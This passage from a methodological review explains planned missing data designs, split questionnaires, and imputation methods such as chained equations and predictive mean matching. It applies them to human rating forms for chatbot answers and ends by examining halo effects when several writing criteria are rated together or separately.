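Planned gaps reduce the precision of estimated associations much more than that of averages. Raters score an attribute in A and one in B together on only 400 occasions, compared with 900 for the full form. If the true correlation is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.06 with 900 occasions and ±0.09 with 400.

The difference matters most for weak associations. With 1,200 full forms, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.08. That chance falls to 68% with 900 full forms, and to 37% with the three-form design if the two attributes are in different partial blocks and the other attributes don't help to predict them.

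Rhemtulla and colleagues calculated how much the other attributes can improve precision, using exact large-sample results instead of simulated data. They started with six variables in blocks A, B and C and no X. When all the correlations were 0.2, covariances between blocks had about a third of the precision that complete data from the same number of people would give, which is just the joint coverage. When the correlations were about 0.6, the design matched the precision of the smaller complete sample, and at 0.8 it was clearly more precise. Adding an X block made almost no difference to these covariances.

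When the predictors were in one partial block and the outcome in another, regression coefficients had about 35% of the precision of complete data, however strong the correlations were. The smaller complete sample had 67%. Strong correlations probably did not help because a regression coefficient depends on what a predictor does not share with the other predictors, and the other variables cannot supply that missing information.

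Moving either the predictors or the outcomes to X solved most of the problem, raising precision to about 70%, compared with 75% for the smaller complete sample. So a developer who wants to know what makes answers seem helpful should put helpfulness in X.

Another remedy is to use the full form some of the time. In the design without X, giving the full form to 30% of respondents while keeping the total number of answers the same raised the precision of the regression coefficients from 35% to almost 50%. In the example with 12 attributes, a developer could use 300 full forms and 800 short ones, for the same total of 10,800 ratings. Raters would then score an attribute in A together with one in B on 567 occasions instead of 400. The developer could also use the full forms to check whether raters score differently when they see all the attributes.

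### Choosing the blocks

When the goal is to estimate averages, attributes that correlate strongly should go in different blocks. For example, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2. If two attributes with that correlation are in the same partial block, they are always missing together, so neither can help predict the other and, ignoring all other attributes, each has an effective sample size of 800. If one is in block A and the other in block B, every form includes at least one of them, and the effective sample size rises to 1,117 for each.

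Simulations from the 1990s found the same pattern. In one that Rhemtulla and colleagues review, respondents answered three of five blocks, and the researchers estimated a regression coefficient between variables in different blocks. With correlations of 0.8 between blocks and 0.1 within them, its confidence interval was 0.6% wider than with complete data. With correlations of 0.1 everywhere, it was more than twice as wide. A complete sample with the same number of answers would have an interval about 29% wider. (The review puts this at 12%, but that is the figure for 20% missing data, and this design had 40%.)

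The rule is different when the goal is to estimate an association. A developer who wants to know precisely how politeness relates to accuracy should put both in the same block, or at least one of them in X, even if the averages become a little less precise.

With several questions per attribute, a developer can protect associations in another way, by spreading each attribute's questions across the blocks. In one of Rhemtulla and colleagues' models, each of six constructs had four questions, one in each of X, A, B and C. Covariances between the constructs had about 90% of the precision of complete data, compared with 75% for the smaller complete sample. In the running example, that would be worth 1,080 full occasions instead of 900. Keeping a construct's questions together is better for studying the questions themselves, such as how closely each one reflects the construct. Rhemtulla and Hancock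 (2016), in *Planned Missing Data Designs in Educational Psychology Research*, describe simulations in which it also gave the most precise averages and variances for scores that combine a construct's questions. (Readers who look up this research should know that "between-block" means spreading a scale's questions in some papers and keeping them together in others.)

Spreading the questions does not take much planning if the scales are long. Lang, Moore and Grandfield (2020) tested this in *A novel item-allocation procedure for the three-form planned missing data design*, using 5,244 exercise participants' answers to 40 questions on three scales. They drew samples of 100 to 500 people, deleted answers according to nine versions of the three-form design, and filled the gaps by multiple imputation. They repeated this 495 times for each of the 45 combinations of version and sample size. Allocating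 questions to A, B and C at random worked as well as spreading each scale deliberately. Choosing the questions for X at random worked as well as choosing them based on earlier analyses, or slightly better.

Random allocation works because chance usually spreads a long scale's questions fairly evenly across the blocks. The scales in the test had 13 or 14 questions, and Lang and colleagues recommend the method for scales of 12 or more. For scales with 5 to 11 questions, they suggest random allocation with at least one question in each block, though they had not tested this. They would allocate shorter scales by hand. If 12 questions are split at random into four equal blocks, a four-question scale has one question in each block only 16% of the time.

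A developer who asks only one question per attribute has no multi-question scale to spread across the blocks. The developer should instead run a pilot in which raters answer every question, use it to estimate the correlations between attributes, and put the most correlated attributes in different blocks.

Developers can also have the software draw a new subset of questions for each occasion instead of using fixed blocks. Schoemann, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Three-Form Planned Missing Data Design*, simulated this with 24 questions on four constructs, 25% missing answers, and samples of 100 to 700. They found no difference from the three-form design in estimates, standard errors or power, although the models took two to three times as long to fit.

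When each attribute is a single question, drawing a new random subset each time covers pairs of attributes more evenly than the three-form design does. If raters score a random 9 of 12 attributes on 1,200 occasions, each attribute gets about 900 ratings, as many as full forms would give for the same total number of ratings, and each pair is rated together about 655 times. In the three-form design, the attributes on every form get 1,200 ratings, but some pairs are rated together only 400 times.

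### How large to make X

Each attribute placed in X leaves fewer ratings for the partial blocks. The table shows this effect for 12 attributes and a total of 10,800 ratings. The last column gives the R² at which the average for an attribute in A is as precise as it would be with 900 full forms.

| Attributes in X | Ratings per occasion | Occasions | Ratings of an attribute in A | Joint ratings of A and B | Break-even R² |
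|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1,350 | 900 | 450 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,080 | 720 | 360 | 0.60 |

If a developer wants only averages, leaving X out is the best choice. Every attribute then has 900 ratings, and any correlation between blocks can make the averages more precise. The usual advice to include X comes mainly from studies of associations, especially between constructs measured with several questions each.

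Rhemtulla and Hancock recommend X for variables that are central to the research and for the most reliable question on each scale. They also say that a clinical questionnaire should always cover suicidal thoughts. Harmlessness belongs in X for a similar reason if a developer has to act on individual harmful answers. In one study they cite, half of the questions were in X, which makes sense when the sample is small and the researcher needs to keep most of the precision.

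Using more partial blocks shortens the forms further, but joint coverage falls quickly. With four partial blocks and two on each form, there are six forms, and raters score any two attributes from different partial blocks together on a sixth of the occasions. With six partial blocks and still two on each form, there are 15 forms, and joint coverage is 1/15, or 80 out of 1,200 occasions.

### Repeated measurement

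Researchers can also leave out whole measurements when they follow people over time. To see whether a chatbot gets worse during long conversations, a developer might have raters score each one at only some of five points in the conversation.

If change is linear, the measurements should be close to the beginning and the end. *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models* (Brandmaier, Ghisletta and von Oertzen, 2020) compares how accurately each choice of three out of five equally spaced times measures an individual's rate of change. The error variance was 3.46 for times 1, 2 and 5, 3.75 for times 1, 3 and 5, and 15 for times 1, 2 and 3. The paper also cites a simulation with a fixed budget of $100,000 and a cost of $20 per measurement, enough to measure 1,666 people three times or 1,250 people four times. When no one dropped out, the best planned missing design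 measured everyone at time 5 and at one of the four earlier times.

These results depend on what the researcher wants to estimate. In a study that Rhemtulla and Hancock review, a design with 36% of the measurements missing, mostly in the middle, was as likely to detect a programme's effect on people's rate of change as a complete study with 83% of the participants. A complete study with the same number of measurements would have had only 64% of the participants. But in another simulation, which used a similar pattern and didn't assume that change was linear, estimates of the rate of change were less than half as precise as with complete data. A developer who expects a chatbot to fail suddenly, for example when a conversation exceeds its context window, should measure around that point.

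Having several raters judge the same answer is also repeated measurement. If an answer has three raters, the developer can give each a different form. The answer then has three ratings on every attribute in X and two on every other attribute, and every pair of attributes appears together on at least one form. If each rater's form were chosen at random, all three would get the same one a ninth of the time, and the answer would have no ratings on a whole block.

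### Small samples

The variance formula assumes a reasonably large sample, and in a small one the software may not find a solution. Jia, Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Planned Missing Data Designs with Small Sample Sizes*, simulated the three-form design with 60 to 300 people and three constructs, each with three questions. They put one question per construct in X and deleted another 5% of the answers at random, which left 28% missing in total.

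With 60 people, maximum likelihood found a solution in 71% of the samples, and multiple imputation in 55%. The test was stricter for imputation, because the model had to reach a solution in all 20 completed datasets. Maximum likelihood reached 90% with 90 people, and imputation with 110. Jia and colleagues recommend at least 90 people for maximum likelihood and 115 for imputation, so that the covariances are unbiased as well. A model of three constructs at three points in time needed 130 people for maximum likelihood and 175 for imputation.

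With 60 people, only about 20 answer any given pair of partial blocks, so the failures are not surprising. Most feedback datasets are far larger, but a developer who fits a separate model for each language or type of prompt could easily have fewer than 100 occasions in some groups. Repeated ratings of the same items, or many ratings by the same few people, contain less information than the same number of independent ratings. The averages remain usable in these small groups because they don't require a model of the correlations.

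### Do shorter forms improve the answers?

These calculations don't include any improvement in the answers themselves from using a shorter form. Rhemtulla and Hancock describe some evidence for it. In one study, students took either a two-hour test that did not count towards their grades or a random half of it. Those who took half scored slightly higher, by 0.17 standard deviations. In another, pupils answered a questionnaire about suicide before a prevention programme and again three months later. The second questionnaire was skipped entirely by 21% of those who got the full version the first time, compared with 7% of those who got a short version.

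A researcher could also get these benefits without a planned missing data design, by giving everyone the same reduced set of questions. Zhang and Sackett (2023), in *Planned missingness*, summarise comparisons in which the two approaches performed equally well under many conditions. Those comparisons are less relevant to attributes measured by a single question, because a fixed short form would drop some of these attributes altogether.

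A field test by Schoemann and colleagues is harder to interpret. They randomly gave real-estate agents either all 163 questions of a work survey or a three-form version with 110. In both groups, fewer than 1% of the answers were missing for unplanned reasons. The groups also did not differ in their intention to leave their jobs, which was measured at the end of the survey. The researchers concluded that there were no major differences and no sign of fatigue, possibly because the survey took only about 15 minutes.

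However, average work engagement was 1.1 standard deviations lower among agents who got the full survey, a very large difference between randomly assigned groups. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because the engagement questions came at the start. The statistical model could have produced the difference, since two of the engagement questions also behaved differently in the two groups. Alternatively, the agents may have answered differently depending on which other questions they saw, in which case a larger sample would not remove the difference and the variance formula would not reflect it.

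## Split questionnaires in population surveys and how the gaps are imputed

Survey statisticians developed a design similar to the three-form design, but for different users. A psychologist usually knows which model to fit and can fit it to the incomplete data with maximum likelihood. A survey institute publishes one dataset for hundreds of researchers whose analyses it can't foresee, so it prefers to give them a complete table.

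Trivellore Raghunathan and James Grizzle proposed the split questionnaire design for this purpose in 1995. Simple matrix sampling draws each respondent's questions at random, which can leave pairs of questions that nobody answered together, as Axenfeld (2023) explains in *Imputation of Missing Data From Split Questionnaire Designs in Social Surveys*. Rässler, Koller and Mäenpää (2002) note in *A Split Questionnaire Survey Design applied to German Media and Consumer Surveys* that earlier ways of splitting questionnaires sometimes left very few respondents for analyses of several variables at once.

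Raghunathan and Grizzle put the questions into fixed blocks and set two rules: every form contains at least two of the rotating blocks, and every combination of blocks can occur. Some respondents then answer any given pair of questions together. With b rotating blocks and k of them on each form, the joint coverage of two questions from different blocks is

k(k − 1) / (b(b − 1))

With three of five blocks on each form, this is 6/20, or 30%. In a sample of 2,000, that gives 600 respondents for every such pair. But as with PISA's rotated questionnaire, if an analysis uses questions from too many blocks, no respondent will have answered all of them. The second part of the proposal was therefore to fill the gaps by multiple imputation.

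They tested the design in two simulations. In the first, they took the complete answers to an existing long survey, deleted the parts that various split designs would not have collected, and compared the results. They concluded that "little is lost" in means and standard errors. The second examined how efficient the design was and how robust the imputation method was. The first simulation covered only results for single questions, and later studies found that relations between questions are much harder to preserve.

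### Filling the gaps one attribute at a time

Raghunathan and Grizzle imputed from a single joint model of all the variables. Such a model is hard to write down for a survey with hundreds of questions, some with yes/no answers, some with counts, and some that apply only to smokers. *A Multivariate Technique for Multiply Imputing Missing Values* (Raghunathan, Lepkowski and colleagues, 2001) replaced it with a sequence of regressions, one for each incomplete variable. Statisticians now call this approach chained equations.

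Suppose a developer has 1,200 rating occasions and three attributes, and raters score two attributes each time. Each of the three possible forms covers 400 occasions. The table shows one occasion for each form.

| Form | Accuracy | Clarity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and clarity | 4 | 5 | – |
| Accuracy and politeness | 2 | – | 3 |
| Clarity and politeness | – | 4 | 5 |

The usual version of the procedure works like this:

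1. The software fills each gap with a random draw from the observed ratings of the same attribute. The missing accuracy rating in the third row might start as a 2.
2. It takes the 800 occasions with an observed accuracy rating and fits a regression of accuracy on clarity and politeness. Suppose the result is accuracy = 0.6 + 0.5 × clarity + 0.2 × politeness. For the third row this predicts 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.6. The software draws a value around this prediction, say 4, and puts it in place of the 2. It does the same for the other 399 gaps in accuracy.
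3. It fits a regression of clarity on accuracy and politeness to the 800 occasions with an observed clarity rating, using the new accuracy values, and replaces the starting values for clarity.
4. It does the same for politeness, which completes the first round.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, always using the latest values, and keeps the last ones.
6. It starts again from step 1 for each further completed table.

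The software also draws the regression coefficients at random from their plausible range, so that the completed tables reflect uncertainty about the coefficients too.

The rounds are necessary because the first regressions use random starting values in place of missing ratings. Of the 800 occasions with an accuracy rating, half have a random value for clarity, which makes the relation between accuracy and clarity look about half as strong as it is. After step 3 the random values are gone, and the estimates improve from round to round. Axenfeld used 15 rounds. The 2001 version avoids random starting values by beginning with the variable that has the fewest gaps, predicting it from the complete variables only, and then adding the other variables one by one.

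The imputations are not guaranteed to converge, because regressions chosen separately may not be compatible with any single joint distribution. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such problem in several real datasets.

Chained equations also can't replace data that the design never collects. No occasion in the example has all three ratings, so the data can't show, for example, whether clarity and accuracy are more closely related in polite answers than in rude ones.

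### Predictive mean matching

Predictive mean matching uses the prediction only to find similar occasions, since a prediction such as 3.6 isn't a rating anyone can give on a scale from 1 to 5. The software looks for occasions with an observed accuracy rating and a prediction close to 3.6. If the five closest have actual ratings of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, it picks one of these at random. Every imputed value is then a rating that somebody gave, and ratings that are rare in the observed data stay rare in the imputed data. The method works less well when there are few similar occasions, as there might be for extremely bad answers, because it then has to use ratings from less similar ones.

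A model that estimates the probability of each of the five ratings has many more parameters. Axenfeld cites a rule of thumb of ten cases for each combination of a predictor category and an outcome category. By that rule, predicting one five-point attribute from ten others would require 10 × 50 × 5 = 2,500 cases.

Axenfeld compared several methods on 4,061 people's answers to 61 questions from the German Internet Panel, an online survey of the German population. Axenfeld repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 people, deleted 40% of the answers to 50 of the questions according to a split design, and imputed the deleted answers. The table shows how far off the correlations were on average over 1,007 repetitions, for the 85 pairs of questions with a true correlation stronger than 0.20.

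| Imputation method | Middle half of the biases |
|---|---|
| Random draws that ignore all other answers | about −65% |
| Decision trees | −32% to −17% |
| Models for categories, weak predictors left out | −32% to −3% |
| Predictive mean matching, all predictors | −14% to −11% |
| Predictive mean matching, weak predictors left out | −5% to −2% |
| Predictive mean matching on condensed predictors | −5% to +1% |
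| A joint model that treats answers as continuous | −3% to +2% |

Treating the answers as continuous preserved the correlations best, but it produces values like 3.6, so the completed data can't be used to count how many people gave the top answer. Axenfeld therefore prefers predictive mean matching on condensed predictors. This method first combines the other variables into a few components (20 in this test), chosen because they vary with the variable being imputed.

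### Which relations the imputation model needs

As the first row of the table shows, a relation that the imputation model leaves out is missing from the imputed values and remains only in the pairs that people answered together. In the example with three attributes, raters score accuracy and politeness together on a third of the occasions. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the imputation of each ignores the other, the completed tables will show a correlation of about 0.2, plus any correlation that comes through clarity. More imputations would not help. Kaplan and Su suspected this mistake in their test with PISA data, where the imputation model left out proficiency.

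The same applies to relations that hold only in part of the data. In another simulation, Axenfeld used the European Social Survey and a published regression that explains immigrants' life satisfaction. Adding as many as 48 irrelevant variables to the imputation model did no harm as long as the software condensed them. But some coefficients were considerably biased when the imputation model used the whole survey sample and the regression used only a subgroup. The imputed data also did not properly reproduce a non-linear effect of age and an interaction with family status, even when the imputation and the regression used the same sample.

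A developer comparing two chatbots could easily run into this problem. Suppose politer answers are less accurate in one chatbot but not in the other. If an imputation model is fitted to both together with no term for this difference, the imputed data would understate the conflict between politeness and accuracy in the first chatbot and introduce a false one in the second. The developer should impute each chatbot's ratings separately if there are enough of them, or at least let the relations between attributes differ by chatbot in the model.

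### Topical blocks or mixed blocks

Raghunathan and Grizzle advised survey designers to put strongly correlated questions in different blocks, so that each can help impute the other. Strongly correlated questions are mostly about the same topic, so following this advice means splitting each topic's questions across blocks. In the German data, the average correlation was 0.16 within topics and 0.05 between them.

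Axenfeld tested how much this matters by dividing 50 rotating questions into five blocks of ten in three ways: one topic per block, all topics spread evenly over the blocks, or questions allocated at random. The questions covered personality, membership of organisations, lobbying and domestic politics. Every respondent got three of the five blocks, plus 11 questions about their background.

With random or evenly mixed blocks, 80% of the estimates of the share of people giving each answer were biased by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the largest bias was 0.6 points. With single-topic blocks, the middle 80% of biases ran from −0.4 to +0.3 points, and the largest was 1.4 points. Estimates also varied slightly more from sample to sample with single-topic blocks.

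All three layouts weakened most of the correlations. In one of the worst cases, a correlation of 0.21 came out as 0.13 with random blocks. Single-topic blocks did better than the others for two questions on the same topic, because 60% of respondents answer both questions if the questions share a block, compared with 30% otherwise. Single-topic blocks did worse for questions on different topics.

Deliberate mixing was hardly better than random allocation. Axenfeld also simulated data in which every question correlated very strongly (close to 0.9) with one other question on the same topic. Single-topic blocks did exceptionally badly there, but the advantage of deliberate mixing over random allocation was still small, because random allocation to five blocks rarely puts both questions of a pair in the same block.

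A survey could instead keep its topical blocks and ask everyone a few key questions from each topic. In a paper accepted in September 2025, Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf tested this with the same German data (*Composition of core modules and item allocation in split questionnaire designs*). They took the question with the highest average correlation from each of the five blocks and moved it to the core, which everyone answers. They counted how many of 268 estimated shares were off by more than a quarter of a percentage point. With single-topic blocks, extending the core reduced that proportion from 32.5% to 24.6%. With random blocks, it was 13% to 14% with either core. The key questions didn't help more because none of them correlated strongly with everything else in its topic.

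These errors are small, given that with 2,000 respondents chance alone puts an estimated share off by about one percentage point. The size of the errors in the correlations is a better reason to avoid single-topic blocks.

Two American evaluations used known correlations to design the forms. One of them, *An evaluation of matrix sampling methods* (Thomas, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2006), used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey and designed each form to include questions that predict the ones it leaves out. According to *Split Questionnaire Design Literature Review* (Cooney, Creel and colleagues, 2020), the estimates had low bias but lost more precision than expected. Some of the health characteristics were rare or only weakly correlated with everything else, so no choice of forms could make them predictable.

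Serious harm is rare in chatbot answers too. The same review describes the statistician James Chipperfield's argument for assigning questions according to what the researcher already knows about a person, because in a diabetes study, one person with the disease can be as informative as 400 without it. A developer knows the prompt before anyone rates the answer, and could ask about harmlessness more often when the prompt is risky. The analysis must then account for the type of prompt.

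The other evaluation reached a different conclusion about blocks. *Split Questionnaire Design Final Report* (Peytchev, 2023) describes work on the 2019 National Survey of College Graduates. The team first split the questionnaire largely by topic. For a second version, they used the full correlation matrix to find variables with too few good predictors in other blocks, and moved some groups of questions to different blocks. They imputed the deleted answers with regression models and with a hot deck, which sorts respondents into groups with similar answers and copies a missing answer from someone in the same group. The table gives averages over 594 estimates, with bias presumably in percentage points.

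| Imputation and blocks | Average absolute bias | Standard error relative to full data |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, topical blocks | 1.12 | 2.89 |
| Regression, adjusted blocks | 1.01 | 2.72 |
| Hot deck, topical blocks | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| Hot deck, adjusted blocks | 0.33 | 1.67 |

The imputation method mattered far more than the blocks, and Peytchev recommends topical blocks because they are easier for respondents. But even the hot deck gave a standard error 1.67 times that of a complete survey of all the respondents, equivalent to a complete survey of only 36% of them.

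The German and American results conflict less than they seem. The American project compared topical blocks with slightly adjusted topical blocks, and never tested fully mixed ones. It also covered only estimates for single variables, for which the German differences were small too. Both projects suggest that optimising blocks with a correlation matrix isn't worth much effort. Whether random mixing beats topical blocks probably depends on how strong the correlations within topics are. In chatbot ratings they can be very strong, as between correctness and helpfulness.

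### Where imputation breaks down

Imputation models fail when a survey has too many variables for its sample. Textbooks recommend at most 15 to 25 predictors, or by another account 30 to 40, but a survey can have hundreds. Decision trees reach the limit even sooner. Each split halves the data, so after about eight successive splits, 1,600 observed answers leave only six people in a group. Four times as many answers allow only two more splits. In the college graduate survey, one program could not process the data. Another initially took over a week, and its models for many variables did not converge.

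Leaving out predictors with correlations below 0.10 reduced the median number of predictors to 11 in Axenfeld's simulation of block designs. However, the completed data then understate those weak correlations. A feedback form with a dozen attributes shouldn't need to drop predictors, unless the developer adds many details about prompts, raters and systems to the imputation model.

A larger sample does not solve the separate problem of weak predictors. In the German data, 82% of the correlations between the rotating questions were below 0.10. If 800 of 1,200 possible ratings are collected, even ten mutually uncorrelated predictors, each correlated 0.10 with the rating, would raise the effective sample size only from 800 to 828, by the variance formula for the three-form design. The completed table would then contain hardly any more information than the incomplete one. Chatbot ratings mostly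 correlate more strongly with each other than survey answers do, although part of that may be a halo effect.

Respondents also skip questions that they do get. In *The Performance of Multiple Imputation in Social Surveys with Missing Data* (2024), Axenfeld, Bruch and colleagues simulated both kinds of gap together, again with the German data. If a design leaves out a share p of the answers and respondents skip a share q of the rest, the total missing is

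1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

so 60% planned and 20% unplanned gaps make 68%. The table shows the biases in correlations of at least 0.2 when respondents skip questions purely by chance.

| Planned gaps | No skipping | 20% skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −4% to 0% |
| 40% | −5% to 0% | −22% to −8% |
| 60% | −18% to −12% | −48% to −35% |

The ranges cover the middle half of the biases. The biases grew quickly once more than about 40% of the answers were missing in total, probably because of low joint coverage, the share of respondents who get both of two questions. With two of five blocks on a form, joint coverage is only 10% for questions from different blocks, or 200 out of 2,000 respondents, and skipping reduces the number who answer both to 128. Axenfeld and colleagues give a joint coverage of 16% for this design and 36% for three of five blocks, but those figures would be right only if the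 survey drew each block independently.

When skipping depended on the unseen answer, the estimated shares were biased more than the correlations. With 40% planned gaps and 20% skipping, the middle half of the biases in the shares ranged from −26% to +14%, compared with −1% to +4% when people skipped by chance. Smaller planned gaps would hardly have helped. In the real panel, people skipped questions 5% of the time on average, but skipped some questions up to 19% of the time. A developer should expect skip rates to vary similarly between attributes, and put the ones that raters often skip on every form.

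### Errors from asking late

All these simulations delete answers from surveys that people completed in full, and treat the full set of answers as the truth. They can therefore show what is lost by asking fewer questions, but not whether people would have given better answers on a shorter form.

Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017), in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, ran an experiment in a web survey of about 18 minutes. The software randomly placed six questions about diet and exercise either early or late in the survey, on average 2.7 or 10.2 minutes from the start. People rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they ate or exercised less or more than they should. The analysis covers 363 people who got the questions early and 369 who got them late. To imitate a split questionnaire, the researchers deleted the answers of a random third of the early group and imputed them 25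 times.

| | Early, complete | Late, complete | Early, a third imputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for eating vegetables | 4.63 | 3.92 | 4.64 |
| Average absolute bias, six questions | – | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Average mean square error | – | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of vegetables with sweets | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Variance in body mass index explained | 25% | 17% | 18% |

The mean square error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it includes error from both asking questions late and imputing answers. By this measure the split questionnaire was clearly better. It was also better for the correlation between vegetables and sweets, which should be negative because one is healthy and the other isn't. For body mass index, imputation added nearly as much error as asking late. A different imputation model, which treated the answers as categories, raised that figure to 22% but made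 the estimated correlations much less certain.

The comparison somewhat favours the split questionnaire, because its data come from the same people as the standard it is judged against, while the late group consists of different people. The comparison also assumes that the early answers are correct. People asked late may have rated their diet lower because of the questions they had already answered, which would be a context effect and not fatigue. The weaker relation with body mass index suggests that the late answers were less accurate, but with so few people, the difference between 25% and 17% could be due to chance.

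Still, the experiment shows what a simple count of ratings misses. In the running example with 12 attributes, an attribute in block A gets 800 ratings, compared with 900 from full forms for the same total. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and nothing helps to predict the missing ones, the variances of the mean are 1/800 and 1/900. The difference is 0.00014, so a bias of just 0.012 standard deviations on the full form would cancel the advantage of its extra ratings. With more data the variances shrink and the bias doesn't, so an even smaller bias would be enough. (A bias that is the same for every chatbot would not affect comparisons between them, but carelessness also weakens correlations, and that would remain.)

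Shorter forms may benefit raters less than survey respondents, who finish sooner. Raters usually go on to the next item, and if a developer uses the saved time to have them rate more items, they will be just as tired at the end of the day.

### Keeping a mixed form readable

Cooney and colleagues object to mixed blocks on psychological grounds. People recall information about a topic more easily once they are thinking about it, so jumping between topics takes more effort and makes their answers less accurate. Earlier questions also affect how people understand later ones, and with split forms, the questions that come before a given question vary between respondents.

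Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf answer part of this objection. The blocks determine which questions a person gets, but the survey can still show them in their usual thematic order, so the respondent sees the ordinary questionnaire with some questions left out. A rating form can do the same, for example by always putting the attributes about facts before those about style. An attribute will still appear next to different attributes on different forms, and simulations can't show whether that changes the ratings.

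Mixing topics within blocks has another drawback in human feedback, because attributes on the same topic often require the same work. Suppose a questionnaire covers 12 attributes, four each on facts, writing and harm, and raters score eight of them on each of 1,200 rating occasions. Checking the facts in an answer takes three minutes, however many factual attributes the rater then scores. If each block covers one topic and each form has two of the three blocks, a third of the occasions need no fact-checking, and checking takes 40 hours in total. If every block mixes the topics, raters have to check the facts every time, which takes 60 hours for the same 800 ratings per factual attribute.

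A developer can therefore have good reason to keep topical blocks when one topic takes much more work than the others. Moving one key attribute from each topic to the common part would help the imputation a little, but if one of those attributes is accuracy, every rater would have to check facts, which topical blocks avoid. It may be better to give different forms to the raters of the same answer.

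## Five writing criteria rated together or one at a time

The halo effect is one reason ratings might depend on which attributes are on the form. A rater who likes a text tends to score it higher on everything, and one who notices bad spelling may also mark down its logic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike.

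There is evidence of halo in ratings of chatbot answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark ten kinds of error, and included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. Their ratings of repetition and formatting, which are easier to check, were not affected. In another test, the researchers had models write more or less assertively. Compared with the researchers' own careful annotations, workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers.

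To measure how much a rater's scores on different attributes influence each other, researchers can have people rate the same texts on several attributes at once and on one attribute at a time, then compare the scores.

### The same texts, rated both ways

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, compared rating five writing criteria together with rating them one at a time. Workers on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, wrote 50 reviews of a favourite restaurant and 36 usable personal profiles for an imaginary job application. Workers then rated these texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Some tasks asked for one criterion and paid $0.02, so a full set of five ratings cost $0.10. Others asked for all five, in random order, and paid $0.05.

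Each text got 100 ratings per attribute when the attributes were rated separately. In the combined task, each review got another 74 ratings per attribute and each profile got another 100.

| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, together | Profiles, separate | Profiles, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.643 | 3.638 | 3.428 | 3.452 |
| Variance across attributes | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
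| Variance across texts | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |

The second row takes one worker's ratings of one text, computes their variance across the attributes, and averages this over all workers and texts. For example, ratings of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.5, and ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 have a variance of 0.3. Workers distinguished less between attributes when they rated them all at once. The variance was 37% lower for reviews and 28% lower for profiles, while the average rating barely changed.

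These figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly the attributes correlate. When workers rated reviews on all five attributes together, a worker's average for a text had a standard deviation of 0.905, or a variance of 0.819. About a fifth of 0.338 comes from differences between the attributes, which leaves 0.751 that they share. Their average correlation is then 0.751/(0.751 + 0.338), or about 0.7. The same calculation for separate ratings gives about 0.5. (Both figures include differences in severity between workers, which also make one worker's ratings resemble each other.)

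The combined task seems to be good value for a developer who wants only averages, because a dollar buys 20 ratings of each attribute instead of 10. However, the averages in the table pool all the attributes and texts, so they could stay the same even if halo raised the coherence scores of well-spelled texts and lowered those of badly spelled ones.

### Halo or noise

Ito and Kashima conclude that the smaller variance confirms a halo effect. The experiment can't quite establish this, because the two conditions differed in more than the number of attributes.

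Workers chose their own tasks instead of being randomly assigned to conditions. The researchers published each separate task on a different day, and the combined task on other days. The paper is inconsistent about whether the combined task came first or last. Of the 549 workers who rated reviews, 137 did both kinds of task, as did 262 of the 589 who rated profiles. People who had already judged a text on one attribute may have remembered their impression of it when they judged the next, which would make the separate ratings more alike and hide some of the halo effect.

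Other differences between the conditions would exaggerate the drop. Computing a variance across attributes requires at least two ratings of the same text by the same worker. In the separate condition, only workers who came back for a second task could supply these. For reviews there were 169 of them, and they may have been more careful than the average worker in the combined task. The significance tests also treat more than 9,000 worker-text pairs as independent, although they come from a few hundred people. The published p-values therefore overstate the certainty, though the drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

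The most serious problem is that separate sittings add noise. If a worker feels generous on Monday and strict on Tuesday, that mood shifts all five ratings equally in the combined task and does not affect the variance across attributes. In separate tasks, each attribute gets a different day's mood, which adds to the variance and looks like careful discrimination. For reviews, day-to-day shifts with a standard deviation of only 0.45 points would add 0.2 to the variance, which is the whole difference between the conditions. For profiles, 0.39 points would be enough. Shifts of this size are quite possible. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites research in which people re-rating the same thing were less consistent in the middle of the scale than at the ends, and the workers here mostly avoided the ends.

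The data could support a sharper test that compares how far apart a text's average ratings on the five attributes are in each condition. Averaging each attribute's ratings over 100 workers cancels most of the variation caused by their moods. If the averages are closer together in the combined condition, workers blurred the attributes, but if they are equally far apart in both, most of the extra variance in the separate ratings was noise.

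An earlier experiment offers some evidence against the noise explanation. In *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), crowd workers rated sentences that three computer programs had generated from structured data. They rated naturalness, informativeness and overall quality either together in one task or in three separate tasks. On a six-point scale, agreement between workers about overall quality rose from 0.02 to 0.41 when they rated it separately, whereas added noise would have lowered agreement. But agreement about informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

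The correlations in that experiment did not all fall either:

| Correlation on the six-point scale | One task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Much of this could be due to what the workers saw. In the separate tasks, those who rated naturalness did not see the source data, while those who rated informativeness and quality did. When overall quality was the only question, workers probably judged it largely by comparing the sentence with the data. Changing the form can therefore change how raters understand an attribute, as well as how much their scores influence each other.

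### A model with a shared impression

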